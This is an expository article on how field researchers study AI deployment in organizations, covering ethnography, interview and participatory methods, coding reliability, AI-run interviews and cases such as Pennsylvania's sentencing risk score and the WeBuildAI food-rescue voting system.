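# Field research on how organizations deploy AI: ethnography, interviews and participatory studies

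## What field researchers study when an organization adopts AI

Field researchers study AI deployment, which is the use of an AI system in an organization's real work, with its rules, staff and deadlines. For example, Pennsylvania's deployment of a new risk score began in July 2020, when its criminal courts had to start consulting the score at sentencing, not during the years of statistical work beforehand. Researchers go to workplaces such as courts, hospitals, newsrooms and welfare offices, where they watch staff, interview them, and sometimes design or test a system with them. They want to know what happens after an organization installs the system, which often differs from what its designers planned.

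The state's Sentencing Commission built the score because a 2010 law required it to. The tool added up points for facts such as age and prior convictions, on a scale from 0 to 18, to estimate whether a person would be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. If the total was low or high, the judge saw the words "Additional Information". The Commission hoped the judge would then order a pre-sentence report, a fuller account of the defendant, and use it to consider an alternative sentence. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of the state's criminal judges and found that they overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Judges called it "useless" and "a non-thing", and the Commission's own initial analysis found no effect on sentencing.

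The tool was hardly AI by the standards of 2026, since a clerk could have worked out the score by hand, but its simplicity had little to do with its failure. Even firm supporters of risk assessment criticized this instrument, so Pruss looks for the explanation in the organization. Counties already had their own habits about when to order pre-sentence reports. Years of public objection had led the Commission to reduce the display to a small text box. Judges were poorly informed about the tool. An outside audit in 2019 had checked its validity, accuracy and fairness, but the audit's projections wrongly assumed that every judge would follow the recommendations. Pruss approached 86 judges and suspects that those who agreed to talk knew more than most about such tools. If so, judges outside the sample were probably not using it much either.

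### Intended use and actual use

Field researchers compare how designers, managers or lawmakers expect people to use a system with how people actually use it. The communication scholar Angèle Christin found a gap between the two in both journalism and criminal justice. She observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, then began research in four criminal courts in the United States and France, as Stanford News reported in *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). Editorial managers had put software such as Chartbeat, which counts an article's readers in real time, on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow their numbers. In some newsrooms writers didn't use it, and some avoided it on principle. Many judges and prosecutors treated their risk tools the same way. In *Algorithms in practice*, the academic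 paper from this fieldwork, Christin calls the gap "decoupling" and lists foot-dragging, gaming the system and open criticism as the tactics behind it.

Professionals ignore new tools for different reasons. Pruss interprets Christin's court study, and a similar study of police officers in Los Angeles, as showing that professionals feared a new tool would monitor them and limit their use of their own judgment. Pennsylvania's judges also ignored their tool, but showed little sign of that fear. A promise not to monitor staff might help where people fear monitoring, but it would not help a judge who never learned what the text box was for.

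People also follow a system selectively. Judges in Kentucky had *discretion*, the room a front-line worker has to decide a case on their own judgment, because the state's pretrial risk tool only advised them. They ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in release grew, although Kentucky had introduced the tool as a bail reform. In Virginia, a sentencing tool would have lengthened sentences for young people, but judges reduced this effect by departing from its recommendations. A high rate of *override*, meaning human decisions that depart from what the system recommended, can therefore be good or bad depending on which cases the humans changed.

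Decades before these tools existed, the political scientist Michael Lipsky called officials in this position street-level bureaucrats. He argued that teachers, police officers and social workers have too many cases to treat each one individually, so they develop routines to get through them, and those routines in effect become the policy that the public experiences. A worker with a full caseload may welcome a risk score as a shortcut or skip it as one more form.

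### Where the research comes from

In the early 1980s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where colleagues were trying to build machines that could hold a conversation. One of their projects was a large photocopier with an "expert help system" to guide its users. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), Suchman used the copier to examine the idea, then common in cognitive science, that people act by carrying out plans in their heads, so a machine can understand them by recognizing the plan.

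Suchman filmed pairs of people who had never used the copier and asked them to make copies together, because two people who share a task talk about what they are doing. Suchman (2021), in *Talk with Machines, Redux*, describes how she sorted the recordings into four columns: the users' actions that the machine could not detect, the actions it could, the effects the users saw, and the designers' reasons for those effects. Very little went into the second column. The copier registered button presses and paper going in and out of trays, but it could not detect the conversations in which users explained what was confusing them.

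Suchman concluded that a plan is a resource people draw on while they act, and that it never fully specifies the action. Even when everything goes as planned, someone has to fit the plan to the circumstances in ways the plan doesn't specify. Her 2021 afterword makes this point to correct a common misreading, that she meant only that things sometimes go off plan. Language models can follow talk that the copier couldn't, so part of her criticism of machines has dated, but her point about plans holds up better. A company rule that staff must "review" AI drafts before sending them is a plan in this sense, because somebody has to decide each time what the review involves.

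Stephen Barley's 1986 study of CT scanners examined a whole hospital department, not just the machine and its users. Barley followed radiologists and technologists at two Massachusetts hospitals before the scanners arrived and for nearly nine months after they began operating. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) recounts the study in detail.

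At the hospital he called Suburban, some of the technologists already knew the scanner, and from the fourth week they worked with radiologists who didn't. The technologists taught the doctors secretly. The doctors, anxious and increasingly hostile, withdrew to their office, and the technologists came to make the routine scanning decisions. At Urban, doctors who knew the technology gave orders, usually without explaining them, to technologists who were new to it. The technologists kept asking what to do next, which convinced the doctors that they weren't trying to learn, and the doctors tightened their control. Urban's technologists gained some independence after a change of staff, but its doctors kept more of their authority throughout than Suburban's did.

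Nobody could have predicted that difference from the scanner's specifications. A *sociotechnical* view treats the technology and the people, rules and institutions around it as one system. On that view, Suburban and Urban had different systems even though they had bought similar machines. Black and colleagues later used Barley's data to build a mathematical model in which a hospital gains most quickly from the scanner when doctors and technologists have a balance of expertise in operating it. Two hospitals are weak evidence for a general law, but the idea is specific enough for others to test.

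Research on industrial automation was more pessimistic. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave them the rest, which includes monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so operators are out of practice when they take over, just when the job is hardest. Monitoring is also difficult, because even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Roughly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reported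 that technology had become faster and more reliable but the same ironies remained.

Two academic fields brought these concerns to AI. Science and technology studies examines how people make and use science and technology. Suchman says researchers learned from it to question the image of the machine as an intelligent partner and to ask what that image leaves out. Human-computer interaction, a branch of computing research, studies how people use computers, usually to improve a design as well as describe its use. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reviews some of this field's work on deployed systems, including a study of warehouse workers who appeared to comply while playing "work games" that undermined a performance metric. It also points out that these studies are hard to compare because each typically covers only one field of work or one arrangement of people and AI.

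### Ways of getting close to the work

*Ethnography* is long, first-hand observation of a group at work. The researcher takes field notes and usually also conducts interviews. Barley's months observing radiologists are an example.

An *interview study*, such as Pruss's, relies on what people can report about their work. Many of these interviews are semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer plans the topics but can follow up on the answers. The interview guide in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) was for hospital staff who plan radiation treatment with an AI tool called RadPlan. Interviewers asked how many alternative plans staff now prepared, how often they double-checked the AI's suggestions, and how "sharp" their intuition felt. But people who have slowly stopped double-checking may not notice the change. *Contextual inquiry* partly avoids this problem because the researcher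 watches someone do a real task and asks about it as they go. For instance, a researcher might sit beside a benefits clerk and ask why she has just deleted the second paragraph of a chatbot's letter.

In *participatory research*, the people affected help set the questions, design the system or judge the results. Pruss paid two consultants from the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, one of them formerly incarcerated, to help shape the interviews with judges. One consultant worried that the score would make judges more likely to ignore the humanity of the people in front of them, so Pruss added questions. In other projects, participants have much more control.

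All these methods tend to turn up *workarounds*, unofficial practices that get the work done when a system or rule doesn't fit it. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a participant's account of one. A university project aimed to let non-technical staff ask questions about a staff development fund through Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The fund's transaction log would have passed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once, so the narrator wrote a short program that condensed it into summary files small enough for Copilot to read. The narrator reports that dealing with territorial managers took more work than the programming. The paper doesn't include the managers' side, so the conflict is best read as one participant's view, though the technical problem and its fix don't depend on who was right.

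### Oversight and alignment research

*Human oversight* is the assigned task of checking an AI system's outputs or actions and correcting them when needed. *Nominal oversight* exists in policy but rarely changes an outcome, because the overseer lacks time, information, authority or motive. In an early example from Bainbridge, an operator whose plant requires a log to force attention to the display writes down the numbers without noticing what they are.

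*Alignment research* is the study of how to make AI systems, including future and more capable ones, act as people intend. Much of it is technical work on how to train and test models. Field research is relevant when a safety plan depends on a person checking the AI's work. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that if a plant uses a computer because human judgment isn't adequate for the task, a human monitor who must decide which of the computer's decisions to accept "has been given an impossible task."

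Alignment researchers look for ways to make that task possible, for example by having other AI systems help with the checking. Field researchers can tell them what overseers do with the hours and authority they actually have. A checking method that works well in a trial won't catch much in an office where nobody has time to apply it. Most of the older field studies concern weak systems, and judges who ignore a text box reveal little about how engineers would supervise a system more capable than themselves. The studies are more informative about the organizations, which will be doing the supervising whether the systems are weak or capable.

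### Four questions

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, but only 26% said their organization had communicated a clear plan for integrating it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found that 12% of workers across 35 European countries used generative AI, which produces text or images, for their jobs in 2024. National figures ranged from under 3% to about a quarter.

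Field researchers start with the choices that go into a deployed system, such as what data it uses and what it predicts. Pennsylvania's Commission, for example, originally planned to predict rearrest but switched to reconviction after members of the public argued that arrests are a poor measure of crime and partly reflect racial profiling by police.

Field researchers also study what people do with AI outputs. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, found that an AI draft became valuable mainly once a worker had made it safe to send to a client. Workers compared tools, checked claims, repaired text that didn't suit local readers, and sometimes gave up on a draft that needed too much repair. A survey would record all these workers as AI users but miss most of this work.

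Field researchers also study who is harmed by a system's errors, which can include people who never use it. Pruss raises the possibility that Pennsylvania's tool, even though judges ignored it, created hidden extra work for probation departments and kept some defendants in jail longer while their cases were pending.

The people who can fix a fault may hear about it if staff complain, but often don't if staff quietly work around it. Lee and colleagues note that their own workaround had this effect, since the better the summary files worked, the less reason anyone else at the university had to notice that Copilot couldn't read the log.

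## How observation and interviews become findings

To learn about a workaround that people don't discuss openly, a researcher has to go where the work happens or find someone willing to talk. Both take longer than a survey, and an early mistake, such as visiting only the teams a manager recommends, is hard to fix once the visits are over.

### Getting in

Most studies inside an organization begin with a negotiation in which a manager decides which teams the researcher may visit, whether she may record, which documents she may read, and sometimes whether the organization sees the paper first. An employer can offer its most enthusiastic team, or refuse access altogether if it expects unfavorable findings. A researcher should worry if one manager nominated everyone she interviewed, or if the staff all describe the tool in the same words as the training slides.

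Researchers employed by the company they study get access more easily, but they may have to give their employer unwelcome findings and may be unable to publish them. Melissa Vogel led a study inside a technology company to find out why so few of its roughly 13,000 engineers used an AI coding assistant. Only the most junior engineers found it useful, and experienced ones considered its output intern-level and a waste of time. Artz and Gamwell (2026), in *AI and Business Anthropology*, summarize Vogel's account of the delicate task of reporting this to senior leaders who had expected good news. According to another essay in the same collection, much of anthropologists' best work for companies stays behind non-disclosure agreements. Nobody can count the unpublished studies, but those with unwelcome results are presumably more likely to be among them.

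Researchers can also reach workers without going through their employer. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) recruited office workers through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Recruiting this way meant they didn't need any manager's permission, but also that they never saw anyone work.

### Choosing whom to study

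Field researchers rarely draw a random sample. They usually pick places and people that differ in ways they expect to matter, much as Barley's two radiology departments differed in who already understood the scanner. Xia and colleagues chose sectors that were adopting generative AI quickly and accepted only people who used it for work at least once a week and whose employers didn't forbid it. Of 25 eligible people, four dropped out or had technical trouble, and the researchers excluded two more because they couldn't verify that the tools those two used were generative AI, which left 19. These rules suit a study of how people learn to use the tools, but they leave out people who tried the tools and gave up or who use them despite a ban. Xia and colleagues state that they weren't trying to produce a generalizable account.

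How many interviews are enough? Arithmetic can answer one narrow version of that question. Suppose a share *p* of a workforce pastes client data into a chatbot, and a researcher interviews *n* people chosen independently of one another. Each interview misses the practice with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of meeting it at least once is

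1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If one worker in ten follows a practice, 20 interviews have a 0.88 chance of including at least one worker who does. If one in a hundred follows it, the chance is 0.18.

A practice that never comes up in *n* interviews could still be fairly common. The 95% upper bound on its true share, *p*, is roughly 3/*n*, which comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*. After 20 interviews without a case, the true share could still be as high as about 15%.

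Both formulas overstate what most field studies can show, because they assume that interviewees are independent and truthful. If the 20 people come from four teams, and whole teams either paste client data or don't, the researcher has effectively made only four independent observations, and the 0.88 falls to 0.34. If half of the people who paste client data won't admit it, the 0.88 falls to 0.64 and the upper bound doubles to 30%.

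### Watching and asking

An observer's notes should separate what happened from her interpretation of it. "She scrolled to the bottom and clicked accept after four seconds" is an observation. "She doesn't read them" is a guess, and it would be wrong if the worker had gone through the same case that morning. Notes written days later tend to include the guess but omit details such as the timing. People may also work more carefully while someone is watching. A researcher can suspect this if they become less careful after the first few weeks, or if the system's logs differ on days when she was absent. Sometimes researchers work from transcripts instead, as in a study of child welfare screening in Douglas County, Colorado.

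Interviews let researchers learn about things they could not have observed, such as last year's argument about the software or the reason someone stopped using it. But people tend to describe what they usually do, or what they are supposed to do. They are likely to say yes if asked "Do you check the AI's suggestions?", so it is more useful to say "Tell me about the last one you changed", which prompts them to describe a specific event. It is also informative if they can't remember one.

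Self-reports of AI use can differ from usage records, as a comparison by Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, shows. Of the 1,250 professionals it interviewed, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation (working on a task together with AI) and 35% as automation (AI doing the task directly). In the company's analysis of real conversations with Claude, the split was 47% augmentation and 49% automation.

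Some people probably flatter themselves, but that may not explain the difference between the two sets of figures. The figures may describe different kinds of people, and the first set counts people while the second counts tasks. The logs also don't show what happens after someone copies a draft out of the chat, so a person who spends an hour rewriting it looks the same as one who sends it untouched. Contextual inquiry could distinguish the two, if the worker let a researcher sit beside her and watch.

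### A studio outside the workplace

A researcher observing a workplace may well miss a good deal of AI use because it is *hidden use*, meaning use of AI tools that the employer has not approved or that workers conceal. Workers who hide it from their managers have good reason to hide it from a researcher whom those managers let in. Alcaras and Ricci (2025), in *Configuration Work*, dealt with this by moving the research out of the workplace. They set up what they call a studio at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, where participants met regularly over about seven months to go through their own use of language models, away from bosses and colleagues.

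The first group was eight final-year master's students who were also doing internships, consulting projects or research jobs. Each began with an individual interview. They then worked through exercises from a 120-page printed workbook, annotating their old conversations with the models, comparing several models' answers to the same prompt, and drawing diagrams of how it had felt to pursue a particular goal. They brought the results back to the studio and discussed them as a group. By the end, Alcaras and Ricci had 30 hours of recorded meetings, 8 hours of interviews, 400 workbook pages and more than 600 conversations that participants had donated.

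Some of this evidence would have been hard to collect in an office. Charlotte, who had interned at international agencies, told the group that she asked ChatGPT for a short script before phone calls, especially calls in English, her second language. She hardly ever looked at it, but having it made her feel prepared. She called this "silly work". Alcaras and Ricci had already noticed similar uses in other participants' private logs, so they had evidence beyond her account.

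They mainly argue that a general-purpose model doesn't fit a particular job until the worker makes it fit, and they call that labor "configuration work". Participants broke tasks into pieces the model could handle, spent time on prompts and checking, and gradually adjusted what they expected of it. Several felt their work had become duller.

The studio method has its own weaknesses. Nobody watched the students at their desks, so the context for the logs came from the students' memories. Alcaras and Ricci paid the participants and gave them professional accounts for several models, and months of exercises about their own AI use could easily have changed how they used AI. Eight students at an elite university are also an unrepresentative sample of workers. Alcaras and Ricci report similar material from two later groups, one of mid-career artists and cultural producers, but they don't claim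 that every worker will have these experiences.

### From notes to themes

*Thematic coding* means labelling passages of notes or transcripts and grouping the labels into themes. Take an invented example, in which an insurance claims handler talks about an AI system that recommends paying or refusing each claim:

> "I do read them, mostly. But Mondays there's sixty waiting, so if it's a small amount I just accept. If I change one I've got to write a reason, and then my team leader asks me about it. Nobody's ever asked me about one I accepted."

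A researcher might code it like this:

| Words | Code |
|---|---|
| "Mondays there's sixty waiting" | Queue sets the pace |
| "if it's a small amount I just accept" | Amount decides how closely she checks |
| "I've got to write a reason" | Changing takes extra work |
| "my team leader asks me about it" | Changing draws questions |
| "Nobody's ever asked me about one I accepted" | Accepting draws no questions |

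The first two codes could join others about how staff ration their attention. The last three belong together and suggest the theme that disagreeing with the system is harder than agreeing with it. That theme is a claim about how the office works and could be wrong, whereas "workload" would only be a topic. Weak studies often stop at topics, which are safe because nobody can disagree with them.

The researcher then looks for deviant cases, meaning people who don't fit the theme. Suppose a second handler has the same queue and the same form but changes recommendations every day, and her team leader never asks about it. The team leader's questions then probably matter more than the form. If a third handler gets plenty of questions and still changes many recommendations, the theme needs to be revised or dropped. If every quotation in a paper supports its theme, the researcher may not have looked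 for deviant cases.

Alcaras and Ricci had expected some of their students to enjoy coaxing better answers out of the models. Guillaume seemed the most likely to, since he was known in the group for playful experiments, but he told them there was "no joy in it". His answer is therefore stronger evidence for their finding that nobody enjoyed using the models than the same answer from a student who disliked them from the start.

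Some research teams also measure whether two people apply a code in the same way. Suppose two coders read 100 passages and decide whether each one shows "changing draws questions". Both say yes to 20 and both say no to 65. The first coder alone says yes to 8, and the second alone to 7. They agree on 85 passages out of 100, which sounds good, but they would agree often even if they were guessing, because both of them mostly say no. The first coder said yes 28 times and the second 27 times, so chance alone would produce agreement of

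0.28 × 0.27 + 0.72 × 0.73 ≈ 0.60.

*Cohen's kappa* is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could have been:

(0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.62.

The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions*, a guide to thematic analysis, describes a convention that treats agreement above 0.80 as very good. These coders would normally discuss their 15 disagreements, tighten the definition and try again.

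The score can mislead when one rating dominates. In *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), two coders rated the relevance of interview answers on a five-point scale. They gave the same rating 93% of the time, but a version of kappa for such scales came to only 0.41. Almost all the ratings were 5, so chance would have produced nearly as much agreement.

*Reflexive thematic analysis*, developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, rejects such scores. In their view, a passage doesn't have one correct code that careful readers should find. The analyst produces a reading using her knowledge and perspective, and a high kappa shows only that two people have learned to read alike. *When Antibiotics Are Refused*, an interview study in Jordan, is a typical example. One researcher led the coding, and a second read six of the early transcripts. They used their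 different readings to question their own assumptions and didn't calculate a score because they weren't looking for agreement. Readers have to judge such a study by its quotations and reasoning, so they have to trust the analyst more.

Some experimental evidence now suggests that agreement between coders is not the same as quality. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained people and five language models applied a scheme of 72 codes to messages that teachers and other educators had sent to an AI platform. On a scale from 0 (no codes in common) to 1 (identical), the people's overlap with one another was 0.52 and their overlap with the models averaged 0.30. By the usual standard, the models had done worse. But an education researcher who didn't know who had coded what preferred the human coding in 51.5% of cases and the models' in 48.5%, a gap small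 enough to be chance. For several codes, the researcher rejected the reading that the human coders shared. This was only one expert, who may also be biased, but the result shows that three people can agree on a reading that another qualified person thinks is wrong.

### Showing the results and publishing them

Many researchers show participants a draft. Alcaras and Ricci circulated theirs for the students to annotate, then met them to discuss it. Participants can correct factual mistakes and point out jokes the researcher misunderstood. Their reactions don't settle whether the analysis is right, since they may approve out of politeness, and a manager may object to an accurate account of reports that nobody reads. If the text gets milder between drafts without new evidence, someone has probably pressured the researcher.

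Readers can rarely check the raw material. Guven and colleagues published their coders' scores and analysis code but withheld the transcripts because they had promised confidentiality. They also withheld each participant's background details, because age, region and course together would almost identify a student in a group of 41.

Removing names and a few details from interview transcripts gives participants little protection. Anthropic published its interview transcripts with the participants' consent, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 transcripts in which scientists mentioned published work, and used ordinary AI tools with web search to link six of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents. When a study covers a single office, a colleague might also recognize a participant's turn of phrase. Researchers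 therefore usually keep transcripts private, and readers depend on the quotations the researcher picked.

Publication is also slow. Xia and colleagues finished their interviews in January 2025 and presented the paper in June 2026, by which time people had newer models. Some findings become outdated faster than others. Camille, a law student in the Paris group, complained that the models couldn't build on earlier versions of a long piece of legal work. She was talking about the models of 2024 and early 2025, and somebody would have to ask her again to find out whether the problem remains. Charlotte's embarrassment about needing notes for a phone call depended much less on which model she was using.

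### What a field study can establish

If the theme about the claims handlers survives, the study supports the claim that staff in at least one office accept recommendations partly because changing them brings extra work and awkward questions. It also describes how this happens step by step, so that others can look for the same steps elsewhere. It is enough to refute a vendor's claim that staff always feel free to correct the system.

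The finding doesn't show how many insurers have the problem, which would take a survey or logs that cover a known population. It also doesn't show how many wrong decisions get through as a result. To estimate an average effect, the insurer could drop the written reason for some randomly chosen teams and compare their decisions with everyone else's. Technical researchers are right to object to small samples when a paper reports 12 of 19 interviewees as "63% of workers", but that objection is weak against a well-documented mechanism.

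A claim about a mechanism can also be wrong. The handler may sincerely believe she accepts the recommendations because of her team leader, when in fact she finds them convincing. The claim is stronger if the researcher has seen her hover over a recommendation, glance at the form and click accept.

### Interviews run or coded by AI

The 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's comparison tested a Claude-based tool called Anthropic Interviewer. Claude drafted an interview plan from the research goals, and human researchers edited it. Claude then interviewed each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes, choosing follow-up questions as it went. Afterwards, a researcher analyzed the transcripts with Claude, while a separate AI tool grouped the themes and counted how many people had raised each one.

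Twenty interviews will probably miss a practice found in one worker in a hundred, but 1,250 will almost certainly include someone who follows it, provided that people mention it. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, the company's interviewer spoke to 80,508 people in 70 languages within a week, and Claude sorted their answers into categories.

Interviewing more people doesn't correct for how they were selected. The first group came from websites where people do small paid tasks. The second group were already using Claude, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Anthropic acknowledges all of this. Another 80,000 interviews with Claude users wouldn't reveal the views of people who tried it and stopped using it.

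*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the quality of 139 AI-run interviews with that of 24 run by professional human moderators. The AI matched the professionals in depth and covered more themes. On a budget of about $5,000 per method, the AI interviews also uncovered more customer needs, though people sounded more engaged when talking to a human. The two groups were recruited separately, and the interviews were about windows and doors, a subject few people have reason to lie about.

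Guven and colleagues randomly assigned people to a text chat with either a human or a small AI model. The AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with the humans' 14, and collected 65% more text. Guven and colleagues doubt that the amount of text measures an interview's depth, which is a question of *construct validity* (whether a measure captures what it is said to measure). Five of the 20 people in the AI group skipped questions, while nobody in the human group did.

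*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) reports on 66 short AI-run interviews, mostly with software professionals. Most participants liked the experience, but 29% found the questions generic and 27% found them too shallow. The researchers received summaries written by the AI, not transcripts, so they couldn't go back to participants' exact words. This makes the kind of coding shown above nearly impossible. A summary of the claims handler's answer would probably report that she reviews recommendations but faces time pressure, and omit her remark about nobody asking.

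AI interviewers may be well suited to studying hidden use. A fact-checker told Anthropic's interviewer, "I don't tell anyone my process", and one of the students in Paris liked asking ChatGPT things because it wouldn't judge her. None of these studies tested whether people admit more to a machine than to a person, and some people might admit less to a machine that belongs to a large company. An interviewer in a chat window also gets only what people type, so it can ask the handler whether she reads the recommendations but can't observe the four seconds.

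Researchers disagree more sharply about letting AI do the coding. Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) wrote *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries, who argue that reflexive analysis needs a person with a position of their own. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) replied in *Beyond Binary Positions* that refusing the technology entirely would cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere, and argued for using it critically.

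If the analyst's own standpoint is the method, a model can't carry out that method, however good its codes are. That argument doesn't apply to teams that use a fixed list of codes, and the blind comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests that models already apply such lists about as well as trained people. It is less clear how well models build themes. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) reports that a model produced fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst did from the same material. A very large theme can include nearly everyone, even the handler who changes recommendations every day, so a team that uses a model this way should still check the transcripts for people who don't fit the themes.

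## How affected people take part in research and design

Most people in the studies so far answered questions that someone else had chosen. The two consultants Pruss paid helped shape the interviews with judges, but this gave them no say over the sentencing score.

If a city wants software to rank applicants for public housing and promises to involve tenants, the value of that promise depends on how the process works. The organizer usually picks the participants, and a housing department would probably choose different tenants than a tenants' union would. Someone also decides what is open to discussion, which could be the wording on the screen or whether to rank people at all. The tenants will disagree, so someone has to combine their views. They may or may not be able to block the result if they dislike it.

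Researchers can also combine participants' views without a vote. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), six participants each drew a map of Avola, a public-sector algorithmic system, and its governance, and the researchers merged the maps into one. Staff from civil society organizations asked whether Avola's incident reports were only error logs or included caseworkers' assessments of individual citizens, and what anyone did about the reports. A merged map can include such a concern directly, whereas someone would have to turn it into an option before people could vote on it.

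### From consultation to a veto

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, sorted participation by how much power it gives people. She had advised Model Cities, a US federal program for poor neighborhoods, on participation, and most of her examples are unflattering. Her ladder has eight rungs, which the right-hand column applies to the invented housing software.

| Rung | What happens | Housing software |
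|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials recruit people to show support | Tenants' names appear in the press release |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the people as the problem | Rejected applicants get a class on budgeting |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | The city mails out a leaflet |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions | A survey asks what should count |
| 5. Placation | People advise, officials decide | Two tenants join a board of ten |
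| 6. Partnership | People negotiate with officials | City and tenants must agree on the factors |
| 7. Delegated power | People hold most of the seats | Tenants have a majority on the board |
| 8. Citizen control | People run the program | Tenants manage the waiting list |

Arnstein calls the first two rungs nonparticipation and the next three tokenism. One of her examples of informing is a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six playgrounds for small children. The neighborhood was half black and half white, but the plan put four of the playgrounds in the white district. When black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about costs per square foot. Most residents didn't understand it, and the residents endorsed the plan. An explanation of a machine learning model could easily end a discussion in the same way.

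A veto belongs at partnership or above on Arnstein's ladder of participation, though it isn't one of the eight rungs. Tenants who could block the software but not design their own would still have real power, because the city would have to negotiate with them. Arnstein warned that the real world might have 150 rungs and that the same practice can appear on several of them. For example, an agency can hire local residents for their knowledge or to keep them quiet.

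Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, use a shorter scale for AI projects, with people consulted, included, treated as collaborators or made owners of the process. They apply it separately to the reasons for participation, the decisions open to discussion, the choice of participants and the form participation takes. A project can therefore score high on one and low on another, for example if it holds long workshops but limits discussion to the buttons in the interface.

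Researchers coded 80 papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design AI, and interviewed 12 of those authors. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. One interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and fewer than a quarter of the papers described meeting the same people more than once.

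None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI, but the search only included papers that described the design of an AI system. If a community had talked a research team out of building one, the project would probably not have been in the sample. The finding that eight of the 80 projects opened up the model to participants is better evidence of limited participation, because the search did not exclude such projects.

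### WeBuildAI, a vote among models

One of the most ambitious attempts to involve affected people in designing a model took place at 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries. In the late 2010s, its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, sometimes for over 100 donations a day, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest pantry saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so short trips tend to favor recipients with less need.

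In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues had the people involved settle this trade-off. Each participant built a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on every donation. Some of the team had already tested voting by learned models in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), using answers to an online quiz about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The *WeBuildAI* participants, in Pittsburgh, knew the work they were building models for. Three staff members, eight recipient organizations, six volunteers (counting one couple as a single volunteer) and six donors built 23 models over a year and were paid $10 an hour.

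The researchers chose the factors from earlier interviews with the same groups. They included travel time, the poverty rate where a recipient's clients lived, and the number of weeks since its last donation. Each participant then saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and picked one from each pair. From these choices the software estimated how much the person valued a recipient:

*u* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₙ*x*ₙ

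Each *x* is a fact about the recipient, such as its poverty rate, and each β is the weight this person gives to that fact. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the method assumes every judgment of a recipient includes some random error and finds the weights that best fit all the answers.

Participants could also write their own rules by giving points to each factor. The 15 who stayed to the end compared the model based on their rules with the one learned from their choices, and ten preferred the learned model. The two models sometimes disagreed. One staff member's written rules favored poor areas, but her choices between pairs favored short trips, and she decided that her choices were closer to what mattered in practice. A recipient organization's manager kept his written rules because he thought policy should come from principles, even though they predicted only 76% of his new choices,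 compared with 90% for the learned model. Neither was wrong, but the preferences the researchers found depended partly on how they asked.

To combine the models, the team used the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which everyone ranks all the options. With *m* options, the one in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points, and the highest total wins. In an invented example with three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0:

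| | Dispatcher | Pantry manager | Volunteer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash Street pantry | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Birch Road shelter | 0 | 2 | 2 | **4** |
| Cedar youth club | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The shelter wins. But if the dispatcher's ranking counts double, the totals become 5, 4 and 3, and the pantry wins. If the youth club then turns out to be closed that day, the dispatcher's two votes for the pantry tie with the other two for the shelter, even though nobody has changed their preference between the two. So whoever sets the weights and the list of options has considerable influence over a Borda count.

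In Pittsburgh, the participants decided how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought that some groups should count for more, and on average they gave 46% of the vote to 412 Food Rescue's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because the staff had only three models, each one carried about five times the weight of a recipient's model and eight times that of a donor's. The software showed a dispatcher the top 12 options with an explanation of the vote, and the dispatcher made the final choice, which nearly all the participants welcomed.

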